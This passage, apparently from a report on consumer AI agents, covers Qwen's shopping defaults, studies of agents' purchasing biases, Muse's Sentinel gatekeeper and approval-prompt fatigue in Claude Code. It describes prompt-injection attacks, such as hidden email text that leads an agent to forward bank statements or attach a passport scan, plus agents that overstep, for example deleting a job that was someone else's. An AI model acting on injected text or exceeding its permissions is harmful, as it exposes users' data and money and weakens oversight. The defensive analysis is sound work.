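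Nielsen also recommends that the agent state its limits before starting jobs that take hours. In one example, a marketing team asks for 1,500 versions of a newsletter, and the agent first shows an estimate of six to ten hours, a $220 spending cap and a promise not to email any customers. The team can tighten those terms before the agent spends any money. The result passes Nielsen's test if someone who has been away can understand the status, the cost and the pending decisions within 30 seconds. These recommendations are expert opinion, and Nielsen doesn't report a trial of them.

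Muse follows much of this advice. Meta promises a complete audit trail, which includes tool calls, scripts and individual steps, according to ClawBeat's summary. Such a log is much more useful to people who already suspect a mistake than to those who don't.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for cheaper car insurance. The agent finds a policy that saves $180 a year and asks for approval. Its log has 42 entries, and the seventeenth records that it copied an annual mileage of 5,000 from an old form, although the user now drives 12,000. The offer looks good, so the user has no reason to open the log and may discover the error only when the insurer disputes a claim.

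If one user in five opened the log and half of those noticed the mileage, nine out of ten would still approve the wrong policy. Those numbers are guesses, but most people in the voice-assistant study didn't open its review feature either. A better first screen would put "based on 5,000 miles a year" beside the price, because the mileage is the one fact that only the user can check.

Nielsen's advice is not quite enough here. It puts risks on the first level but also recommends giving an answer first and its margin of error only on request. That is fine for a restaurant tip, but with the insurance, the doubtful mileage is the risk, and hiding it would break Nielsen's rule about information people need for a decision.

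In a long task, the agent will usually have to pick that fact out of the 42 entries. As Nielsen notes, designers can't place each item by hand when a job runs for a week, so the agent decides what to bring up and what to leave for later. A model's summary can omit the crucial line, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. The full log is worth keeping even if few people read it, because software can record the tool calls without relying on the model's account of them.

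The readable system files can help people who never open them, because one knowledgeable user can inspect Muse's general rules and publish anything alarming. The Hacker News commenter inspected them and gave a favourable verdict. Only the user can check the insurance search this way, because its log is private.

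## Alibaba's Qwen: an agent that chooses and buys

An agent that shops for its user has to fill in many details the user left out, like the mileage in the insurance example. Qwen, the AI app of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, can turn "I want to order a milk tea" into a paid order. Smart defaults supply most of the missing details, based on what Alibaba already knows about the user.

Alibaba opened the Qwen app to the public in November 2025. In January 2026 it connected Qwen to its services, including the marketplace Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the travel agency Fliggy (Alibaba, 2026). An executive demonstrated this by having Qwen order 40 cups of bubble tea. Alibaba then spent 3 billion yuan (about $415 million) on holiday subsidies. Tech Buzz China (2026), in *The Taobao Inside Qwen*, counts over 200 million orders during the holiday, including 10 million milk teas within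 nine hours.

Much of that demand was for free tea. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) quotes Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who got his milk tea and then went back to a rival chatbot. The order count shows that Qwen can handle a huge number of purchases, but not how many people prefer to shop this way.

### One drink order

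Tech Buzz China describes a user in Beijing who typed "I want to drink coffee" one Sunday morning in March 2026. Qwen listed nearby cafés, ranked by rating and delivery time. The user added "Coconut latte, iced, no extra sugar", and Qwen found a shop that sold it and offered a one-click checkout. The table combines this order with what Alibaba and Michigan Public report about addresses, discounts and payment.

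| Choice | What the user said | What the software filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Nothing | A nearby café that sells the drink |
| Item | Coconut latte, iced, no extra sugar | The closest match on that café's menu |
| Size | Nothing | Presumably the café's standard cup |
| Address | Nothing | The user's location or saved address, from Alipay |
| Price | Nothing | The café's price and fees, minus any discounts, which Qwen applies automatically |
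| Payment | Confirms | Alipay, without leaving the chat |

The user accepts all six choices with one confirmation. They can notice an old address at that point, but the checkout can't show them that a café two streets away charges less. Ranking by rating and delivery time is also a default, and someone short of money might have preferred to rank by price. Users can override such defaults by making a more specific request. For example, Qwen's taxi service accepts a request for a clean car under 20 yuan with no ride-sharing.

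Alibaba has since let other companies build agents inside Qwen. Ke's *Qwen App Opens Its Ecosystem to Third-Party Agents* describes how Qwen picks the closest branch and applies coupons when a user orders from the fast-food chain KFC. These agents can also remember customers and suggest repeat purchases. A delivery company's agent can recall a saved address, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026).

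In October 2026 Alibaba was testing a more independent agent, Qwen Go. One tester asked it to arrange compensation for a delayed flight but couldn't remember which flight it was. Qwen Go found the flight in the order history and tried to phone customer service, then switched to text chat when the call failed. The airline-ticket platform offered a voucher, but Qwen Go insisted on cash and got 70 yuan, as National Business Daily reports in *“千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026). The tester had never said they preferred cash. It was a sensible guess, though a frequent flyer might have preferred a larger voucher. The tester could have corrected it, because Qwen Go showed its steps on screen and let the user step in or stop them, according to TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026).

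### Six people try to buy milk tea

In 2026, Liu and Rosala examined Qwen for the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy. In *4 Design Lessons from China's Qwen AI Agent*, they advise designers to make functions easy to find, reuse familiar screens, handle personal data carefully and protect the user's autonomy. Six Chinese users aged 18 to 45 took part in the study, according to *Redundant Entry Points Fix Low Discoverability*, a summary of the findings.

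Five of the six turned first to an ordinary delivery app such as Meituan when they wanted milk tea. Even people who often used chatbots thought of them as a place to ask questions. Qwen also has a "Qwen's Treat" button that opens a menu of tasks and writes the request for the user. The button helped novices, but its broad category "Milk Tea & Catering" could produce a request for noodles. A ready-made request works for something narrow, such as film tickets. For a broad category, the recommendation is to ask what the person wants to drink and offer a few options.

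Participants became more confident when the chat switched to menus and product pages laid out like Meituan's. But Qwen showed shops one at a time in a carousel without showing how many there were, so some participants concluded that there were few and switched apps. Showing a count, such as "12 shops nearby", would have made it clear that the first shop was only a suggestion.

The address caused more alarm. After participants gave Qwen access to their account, it displayed the full address saved in Taobao before they had chosen a drink. The explanation was in inconspicuous grey text. Two participants worried about what else Qwen could see and went back to ordinary apps. The summary contains no mention of errors in the addresses, so an accurate default can apparently still drive people away if they don't know where it came from. The proposed remedy is to use only the postcode while people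 browse and show the full address at checkout.

Participants had the usual controls, since they could edit the order, review it and approve the payment, but missing information still limited their autonomy. A milk tea listed at 1.6 yuan cost 10.2 yuan after delivery and packaging, partly because the order fell short of a 16-yuan minimum. Anyone who picked the shop for its low price had relied on a figure less than a sixth of the real one. Qwen's flight options also left out baggage allowances, so people had to look them up elsewhere.

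Six participants are enough to reveal problems like these but too few to show how common they are. Alibaba may also have changed the screens since the study.

### Why people keep defaults

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. Among those whose default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% of those whose default was to donate and 79% of those who had to choose with no default.

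Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In countries where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% were registered as willing donors, compared with at least 86% where they had to opt out. Actual donations differed far less, since donation also depends on families and hospitals. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations by about 16%. Countries differ in other ways too, so the online experiment is better evidence of the default's own effect.

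Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort. The default may also seem like advice, as when a customer assumes that a café offers the medium cup first because most people like it. Finally, the default serves as a reference point, and people tend to weigh losses from it more heavily than gains. If Qwen first suggests a café that delivers in 15 minutes, switching to a cheaper one that takes 35 may feel more like losing 20 minutes than saving 5 yuan.

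Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in a 2019 meta-analysis, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. They found that defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion turns d into an odds ratio of e^(πd/√3), here about 3.4. At that ratio, if 40% of people would choose an option when they had to ask for it, about 70% would end up with it if it were the default.

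The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and had more effect when they worked as advice or as a reference point. The advice can backfire if people distrust whoever gives it. *The Skeptical Shopper* (2004), by Christina Brown and Aradhna Krishna, found that shoppers who suspected a sales motive behind an expensive default tended to avoid it. So 0.68 is a poor prediction for any one shopping agent, especially one whose users know that its owner profits from their purchases.

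### When the default is for one person

A single default for everyone will suit some people badly. A default inferred from a person's own orders can select oat milk for someone who avoids dairy and ordinary milk for everyone else, without anyone having to ask. This is the main argument for smart defaults, and it is a strong one when the evidence about the person is reliable.

Personalisation also changes how people interpret the default. A medium cup offered to everybody suggests the size most customers order, while "your usual" suggests that the user has already decided, even though the agent may have inferred it from two orders on late nights at work. If the user accepts it again, the third order seems to confirm the agent's guess.

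When an agent names one café in a chat, the user may not notice that there was a choice. Changing a pre-ticked box on a form takes one tap because the alternative is next to it, but a user who wants a different café has to think of others, ask for them and wait. Outsiders will also find the choice harder to see. A journalist can photograph a ticked box on a form, but smart defaults differ between users, so only a comparison of many accounts would show that an agent steers people towards certain shops.

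In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a form about medical care at the end of life with one option already selected. Telling them about the default and its likely influence did not significantly weaken its effect. Labelling an agent's picks "chosen for you" would be honest, but people would probably still accept most of them.

The agent can instead ask, as Johnson and Goldstein did with their third group. Asking about every gap would defeat the purpose of an agent, so it should ask only when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the default is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the trouble of answering.

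Suppose answering a question bothers the user as much as losing half a yuan. There is a 20% chance that the standard cup is the wrong size, which would bother the user as much as losing 2 yuan. The expected loss is 0.4 yuan, so the agent should choose the standard cup without asking. The saved address has only a 5% chance of being out of date, but an error would waste an 18-yuan drink. The expected loss is 0.9 yuan, so the agent should ask. These numbers are invented. A real agent would have to estimate *p*, the chance of error, and it will ask too rarely if it overestimates how well it knows its user.

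### What shopping agents pick

If the user leaves a choice open and the agent has no history to go on, the underlying model's tendencies determine what it buys. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured these tendencies in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock online shop that displayed eight products from Amazon in two rows of four. They told a model to buy one for "a typical person" with no particular requirements, which resembles a request for a coffee with no further details.

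They did this for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 random variations of each. The variations shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", the shop's own recommendation. Because they assigned the labels at random, the results show the effect of the label itself.

To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice. It gives each product *j* a score *U*, the sum of the effects of its position, labels, price and reviews, and the probability that the agent picks it is

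P(*j*) = e^(*U*ⱼ) / (e^(*U*₁) + e^(*U*₂) + … + e^(*U*₈))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, the odds become 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%.

| Starting from a 10% chance of being picked | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
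| With the label "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With the label "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price increase that a place in the top row makes up for | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |

The effect in the table's last row costs users the most. With two of the three models, a product could cost about twice as much in the top row of products as in the bottom row and still be picked equally often. Each model also favoured certain columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two.

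All three models were slightly less likely to choose a paid advertisement and much more likely to choose a product the shop recommended. Advertisers can still gain, because payment often also buys a place in the top row. The company that runs the shop gains more influence than any seller because it controls both the order of products and the recommendations.

The models also made plain mistakes. When otherwise identical products differed by 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the best-rated one 28.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 did not choose the cheapest product in about 9% of tests with a small price difference. Larger differences led to fewer errors.

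Telling a model to ignore a product's position barely helped. Also telling it to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained. Users can therefore improve an agent's choices by stating what they care about, but they can't remove every bias this way. The biases also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, which an agent might receive through a direct connection to a shop.

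Sellers can adapt to these buyers. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This made no significant difference in three quarters of the tests, but in one of the others it raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. Northeastern University's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* reports that agents are also susceptible to dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that steer people towards choices that benefit a website's owner.

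Sellers can also use agents of their own, and an agent may then have to question several before it buys. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated such a market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant with the right dishes and amenities, ask about prices and pay. The researchers scored the purchase as

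utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the dishes. If those dishes cost $12 on average, a complete order for $11 scores 24 − 11 = 13. A $9 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer wanted scores −9.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With a realistic search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than always buying the cheapest matching dishes without checking amenities. Agents can therefore get useful information by asking, as Qwen Go did with customer service.

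More search results made the purchases worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. People delegate shopping partly because software can compare more options than they can, but these agents mostly failed to make those comparisons.

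Bansal and colleagues also tested small models from the Qwen family. Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much. Alibaba's app runs on larger and newer models, so this result doesn't apply to it.

Companies have replaced most of the models in both experiments. Upgrades have reduced simple errors, and the newest models Allouah and colleagues tested almost always kept to a stated budget, colour or brand. But an upgrade can change a bias without removing it. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A user whose agent gets a new model may start receiving different products without changing any settings.

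### Who earns when the agent buys

Tech Buzz China points out that Qwen's orders run through Alipay's payment system, Taobao's merchants and Alibaba's delivery company. Alibaba therefore has a reason to keep each purchase within its own services, even if Meituan sells the same drink for less. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*, commissions or service fees on these purchases are a plausible long-term source of income.

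Alibaba says Qwen can finish a task in one conversation because it is connected to Alibaba's own services. It also points out that users explicitly confirm payments and can review recommendations before going to Taobao to buy. These features are convenient and give users some control, but they don't show how Qwen ranks shops or whether it looks outside Alibaba.

Some evidence suggests that the agent can act against the interests of Alibaba's merchants. National Business Daily describes a tester who got back 52 yuan after Qwen Go checked old Taobao orders for price drops and applied for refunds. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* reports that a shop asked customers in November to stop using Qwen to haggle repeatedly. However, it is harder for users to notice the agent steering them toward a particular shop than to notice a refund.

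Muse isn't tied to one marketplace, but Meta has an interest in purchases too, because it plans to charge a transaction fee. Reece quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Muse would be free for a large amount of use and that Meta expected to profit from the fee over time. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta also sells subscriptions for $20 and $100 a month.

Suppose the fee were 2% and a user's washing machine broke. Meta would earn $12 from a $600 replacement, $9 from a $450 one and perhaps 40 cents if Muse found a $20 part to repair the old one. The fee gives Meta a weak reason to favour the more expensive machine and a stronger one to favour buying over repairing. The fee would matter even more if only some shops paid it.

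Zuckerberg replies that Muse "will make you money", and Meta would indeed lose fees if disappointed users left. Reece thinks the plan is better in some ways than advertising, which rewards a company for keeping people's attention. Meta says it shows no advertisements in Muse and doesn't share people's conversations with its advertising systems. The Next Web calls these commitments real but revocable. They also cover only advertising and data, so they would not prevent Muse from preferring shops that pay a fee.

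*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 participants chose e-books through a chatbot or a traditional search page. People picked sponsored books much more often when the chatbot actively promoted them. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar, those who had used the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep the book, so the experiments don't show that the chatbot left people with books they valued less. A poor choice of e-book costs little, though, and steering someone's choice of insurance or a loan could do more harm.

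### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's payment service. Link creates a card number that works only once, so the shop never sees the user's real card. Meta lists free cover for damaged or lost items and for price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Nothing on the list specifically covers an agent's misunderstanding. The return cover may help if Muse orders a jacket in the wrong size, but it is less likely to help with a meal or a concert ticket for the wrong evening.

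Without such cover, the user usually bears the loss first, because the seller received a clear order and could not have known that the agent had misread its instructions. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract.

In China, whether a user can get out of an agent's mistaken order depends on what it bought. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses the system. If Qwen sends an iced latte to the user's old flat, the user has to pay because the café followed the order. Consumers can return most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason, but fresh and perishable goods are exempt. Under the same law, users are also expected to check the amount and the recipient before they authorise a payment.

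If Qwen instead orders a refrigerator that is too wide for the kitchen, the user can normally return it within seven days at their own expense, if it is in good condition. After that, the user could ask a court to cancel the contract because of a serious misunderstanding, generally within 90 days of discovering it. The law did not anticipate mistakes by agents, so the court would have to decide whether an agent's error counts as the user's misunderstanding.

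The user might also bring a claim against Alibaba. Under the Civil Code, someone who handles another person's affairs is liable for losses they cause, but someone who does so for free is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. It is unclear whether a court would apply this rule to an app. Even if it did, the user would have to show much more than an ordinary mistake, because Alibaba made Qwen's shopping functions free.

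## Muse's Sentinel and Claude Code's prompts: what an agent may do without asking

Qwen waits for the user to confirm before it pays. Alibaba chose this rule, but another company could let its agent spend up to 50 yuan without asking. What an agent may do without asking is a default, like the cup size or the delivery address. It matters more than either because it determines whether mistakes of every kind, not just a wrong cup size, take effect before the user has seen them.

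### How a helpful agent does harm

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic keeps a log of unwanted actions its agents have taken inside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this log to explain why an agent might do something dangerous.

The logged examples show overeagerness, in which the agent understands the task but does more than the user wanted. One user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have been somebody else's. A personal agent could similarly guess which of two dinner reservations to cancel. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared family calendar as the user's own.

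Prompt injection is worse because an attacker directs the agent's actions. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of emails and web pages as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose words carry authority. An email might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the agent to forward the user's bank statements. If the agent takes the line for an instruction, it uses the access the user granted to send the statements away. Mathrubhumi (2026) cites trials before Muse's launch in which test agents opened private photo libraries and personal records while processing untrusted text.

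The planted text can also come from the model itself. Willison describes an OpenAI report on models in training that subverted themselves through their own compaction summaries. The same kind of summary probably lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

Anthropic names another possible cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, but said when it described the log that it did not see this in practice. Whatever the cause, something has to block the action. A permission check is useful partly because it can do this even when the cause is unknown.

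### Muse's computer and its Sentinel

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that it may be under attack, and aimed to limit the damage its mistakes can do. Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice president and engineer, explains the design in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) and concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

Each user's virtual machine has two separate areas. Muse works in the runtime cell, which holds the user's files and the tools Muse runs, while security services run outside it. If planted text gave an attacker full control of the cell, the attacker still wouldn't control the machine, because the cell's administrator has only an ordinary user's rights on the machine.

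Passwords and payment details also stay outside the cell. Muse works with stand-ins, which Mathrubhumi calls surrogate tokens, so it can't reveal the real ones. A separate set of models checks the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for signs of prompt injection.

Sentinel is a second agent that runs on the same machine as Muse. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Muse can't override Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

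Granting one of these permissions doesn't grant the others. Even if someone connects a shop, saves a card and lets Muse read their inbox, Muse still needs separate approval for each purchase, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains. Otherwise, someone who connected a shop to compare prices would have authorised purchases without meaning to.

Meta pays outsiders who find ways around these safeguards. Its reward programme offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Meta therefore probably believes such attacks are possible.

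### One email, from draft to sending

Suppose Omar has let Muse read his email and send messages on his behalf. His landlord writes to ask when somebody can inspect the boiler. The following sequence is a reconstruction from Meta's public descriptions.

Muse reads the message, checks Omar's calendar and drafts a reply offering Thursday after four. Only the text sent to Meta's language model has left the virtual machine, so Omar has nothing to approve yet. Muse then requests permission to send the reply. Sentinel checks the request against Omar's permissions. He allows sending in general, but email counts as a sensitive action, so a prompt appears on his phone. Omar reads the draft and approves it. A service outside the cell supplies the login for his mail account, the message is sent and an entry is added to the audit trail.

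If Omar had granted only read access, Muse could have written the same draft, but he would have had to change the permission or send it himself.

What an approval prompt shows can matter as much as whether it appears. Suppose the landlord's account has been hijacked, and the email contains a hidden instruction to attach the scan of Omar's passport, which Muse follows. The design still keeps his password safe and holds the email for his approval, but the outcome depends on whether he notices an attachment he didn't ask for. If the prompt shows only the recipient and the first line, he'll probably approve it.

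An agent can also leak information by loading a web page. Loading the page transmits its address, and an attacker can trick the agent into writing private data into that address. Anthropic's tests of data theft include secrets hidden this way. A gatekeeper that checked only emails and purchases would miss these leaks, which is a good reason for Sentinel to cover all outgoing traffic.

The safeguard slows Muse down. Mathrubhumi points out that it can work only as fast as its user answers notifications. If Omar is in a meeting until five, the landlord may give the Thursday slot to another tenant.

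Users also have to trust Meta, which built Sentinel. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) objects that Meta controls every part of this check, since it built both the agent that asks and the one that approves, runs the server they share and writes the audit trail. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired that Meta could technically look inside a user's machine, though its policies forbid it. Meta has promised a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, which would address the worry about snooping. Omar still couldn't judge whether Sentinel blocks the right things, since only Meta and outside testers can examine that.

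The audit trail matters most for actions the agent took without asking. If Omar lets Muse answer routine messages by itself, he may learn only from the log that it also answered his sister. It would help if each entry named the permission that allowed the action, so that Omar could withdraw it if he didn't want that kind of reply sent.

### Six kinds of control

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the screens of 22 publicly available agent systems and found six recurring patterns. The table lists these patterns with the products the paper names, and adds Muse and Codex where they fit.

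| Control | What the user can do | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps, live or afterwards | Muse | The reasoning on screen may differ from what produced the action |
| Interrupting and taking over | Pause the agent, or do a step themselves | Operator, Orca, Cocoa | An action may be half finished when the user steps in |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites | Operator, ChatGPT agent | A user who is present may not be paying attention |
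| Custom rules | Set conditions under which the agent must ask | Cursor | The agent may misread a vague rule |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has inferred | Cursor, Gumbo | A company can bury the page deep in its settings |
| Sandbox | See that the agent works in a closed-off area | Muse, Codex | Users seldom learn whether the barrier still holds |

OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent work in a web browser. They take regular screenshots except in watch mode, which requires the user to look on while the agent handles a bank page or an inbox. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't make them concentrate. Gumbo protects privacy differently, by filtering sensitive details out of what it sees on the screen. Cursor, a programming tool, can approve its own actions, but a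 user's custom rules override that setting.

*Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a guide for users of Microsoft's programming editor Visual Studio Code, distinguishes approval prompts from sandboxes, which are easy to confuse. Approval settings determine whether an action may run without confirmation, while a sandbox limits what the running program can reach. If a user approves a harmful command, a good sandbox limits the damage to what is inside it. But the editor's sandbox doesn't block outgoing network traffic unless the user configures that too, so a user could turn it on and wrongly assume that no data can get out.

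Feng and colleagues want regulators to require such controls, starting with those that companies have the least commercial reason to build. Many developers already display an agent's steps because customers like to see them, but few report whether a sandbox is intact. The catalogue doesn't show which controls people would use, and the best evidence on that comes from programmers.

### What programmers do with approval prompts

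Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and people have more reason to object to it. But users probably rejected some of those plans because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw any danger.

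To test whether people pay attention to approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

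The decline fits prompt fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them have been harmless. Fatigue doesn't explain the low starting point of 17%, before the testers had tired. They were working in a test environment, where a ruined file wouldn't have harmed them, and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. People probably do better with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic reviewer.

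Many programmers had already stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of those rules equivalent to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a settings file that pre-approved a command for starting Codex with no checks.

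People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their Claude Code sessions, The Decoder reports. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was above 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looked wrong.

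Other explanations are possible. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caution that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which offer more occasions to interrupt. People who had bad experiences may have quit long before their 750th session.

Consumers differ from these programmers in ways that could raise or lower the figures. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and see far more prompts than somebody who delegates a few errands, so consumers should feel less fatigue. Omar can also judge an email to his landlord better than many programmers can judge an unfamiliar command. But a programmer usually has the work open on the screen, while Omar gets his prompt on his phone in a supermarket queue.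 He also can't unsend a passport scan the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. The habit of supervising an agent by interrupting it transfers worst to consumers, because a personal agent does much of its work when nobody is watching.

### What a missed prompt costs

A small invented example shows how these rates add up. Suppose an agent sends its user 40 prompts a day and the user spends ten seconds on each. That takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes a day. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, one arrives every 25 days on average. The time between harmful actions that get through is

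days = 1 / (*n* × *h* × (1 − *c*))

where *n* is the number of prompts a day, *h* the share that are harmful and *c* the share of those that the user catches. A user who catches half lets one through every 50 days. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, it would be one every 29 days, hardly better than having no prompts.

The user who catches half also stops one harmful action every 50 days, after about five and a half hours of answering prompts. That is too much time to stop an agent from archiving the wrong newsletter, but well worth it to stop one from emptying a savings account. A sensible design would take the severity of the harm into account, which this calculation doesn't.

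### Asking less often

Products can ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse. Muse does not ask before low-risk tasks, partly because, as Meta's executives told Axios, people might approve reflexively if it asked about every small action. Meta also designed its newer models themselves to check with users before important actions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta also recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions.

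The automation company UiPath ranks its agent's permissions in a similar way. By default the agent may read files and search the web, but it has to ask before changing a file, clicking in another app or running a command. Users can set each group of actions to allow, ask or block. Claude Code's automatic mode also lets the agent edit files in the current project without asking, because programmers can easily inspect and reverse those edits.

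Suppose the agent in the example asks about only four of its 40 daily actions, and those four include 90% of the harmful ones. If the user spends 30 seconds on each and catches 80% of the harmful actions among them, reviewing takes two minutes a day instead of seven, and one harmful action gets through every 89 days instead of every 50. The improvement depends on how well the company ranks the actions. Accepting a meeting invitation is easy to reverse, for example, but other people may already have rearranged their week. Reading a file changes nothing, but it may expose the agent to planted text.

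A time-limited permission replaces a series of prompts with one. Omar could let Muse email the 12 guests of a birthday party until Saturday, after which it would have to ask again. Some participants in Malkin, Wagner and Egelman's voice-assistant study already expected permissions to work this way. A "don't ask again" button also spares the user further prompts, but it leaves the permission in force long after they have forgotten the reason for it. The limits on people and purpose matter as much as the date, because if Muse could send any email until Saturday, a planted instruction could still cause it to send harmful ones before then.

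Users don't have to review an action beforehand if they can undo it. An agent can move messages to the trash, save the old version of a document or hold an email for a minute before sending it. If users in the example could reverse three quarters of the harmful actions they failed to catch, lasting harm would occur once every 200 days. But they have to notice the mistake while they can still reverse it, so the agent needs to keep a readable audit trail.

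Agents can also ask for approval of a whole plan before starting. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people consider them before answering. Omar could notice that a party plan includes emailing his former boss and remove that step before the agent drafts the email. The agent might still improvise steps that weren't in the approved plan, so a product would also need some check on individual actions.

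### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic now use another model for much of that checking. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for Claude Code subscribers on 14 August. In late October it began extending auto mode to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users no longer see most of the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user answers three questions instead of 720. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions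 than under the old default.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Auto mode's reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a software project) therefore doesn't permit a mass deletion. A reviewer that could see Yue's original message would have had clear grounds to stop her agent.

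Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers:

| Measurement | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
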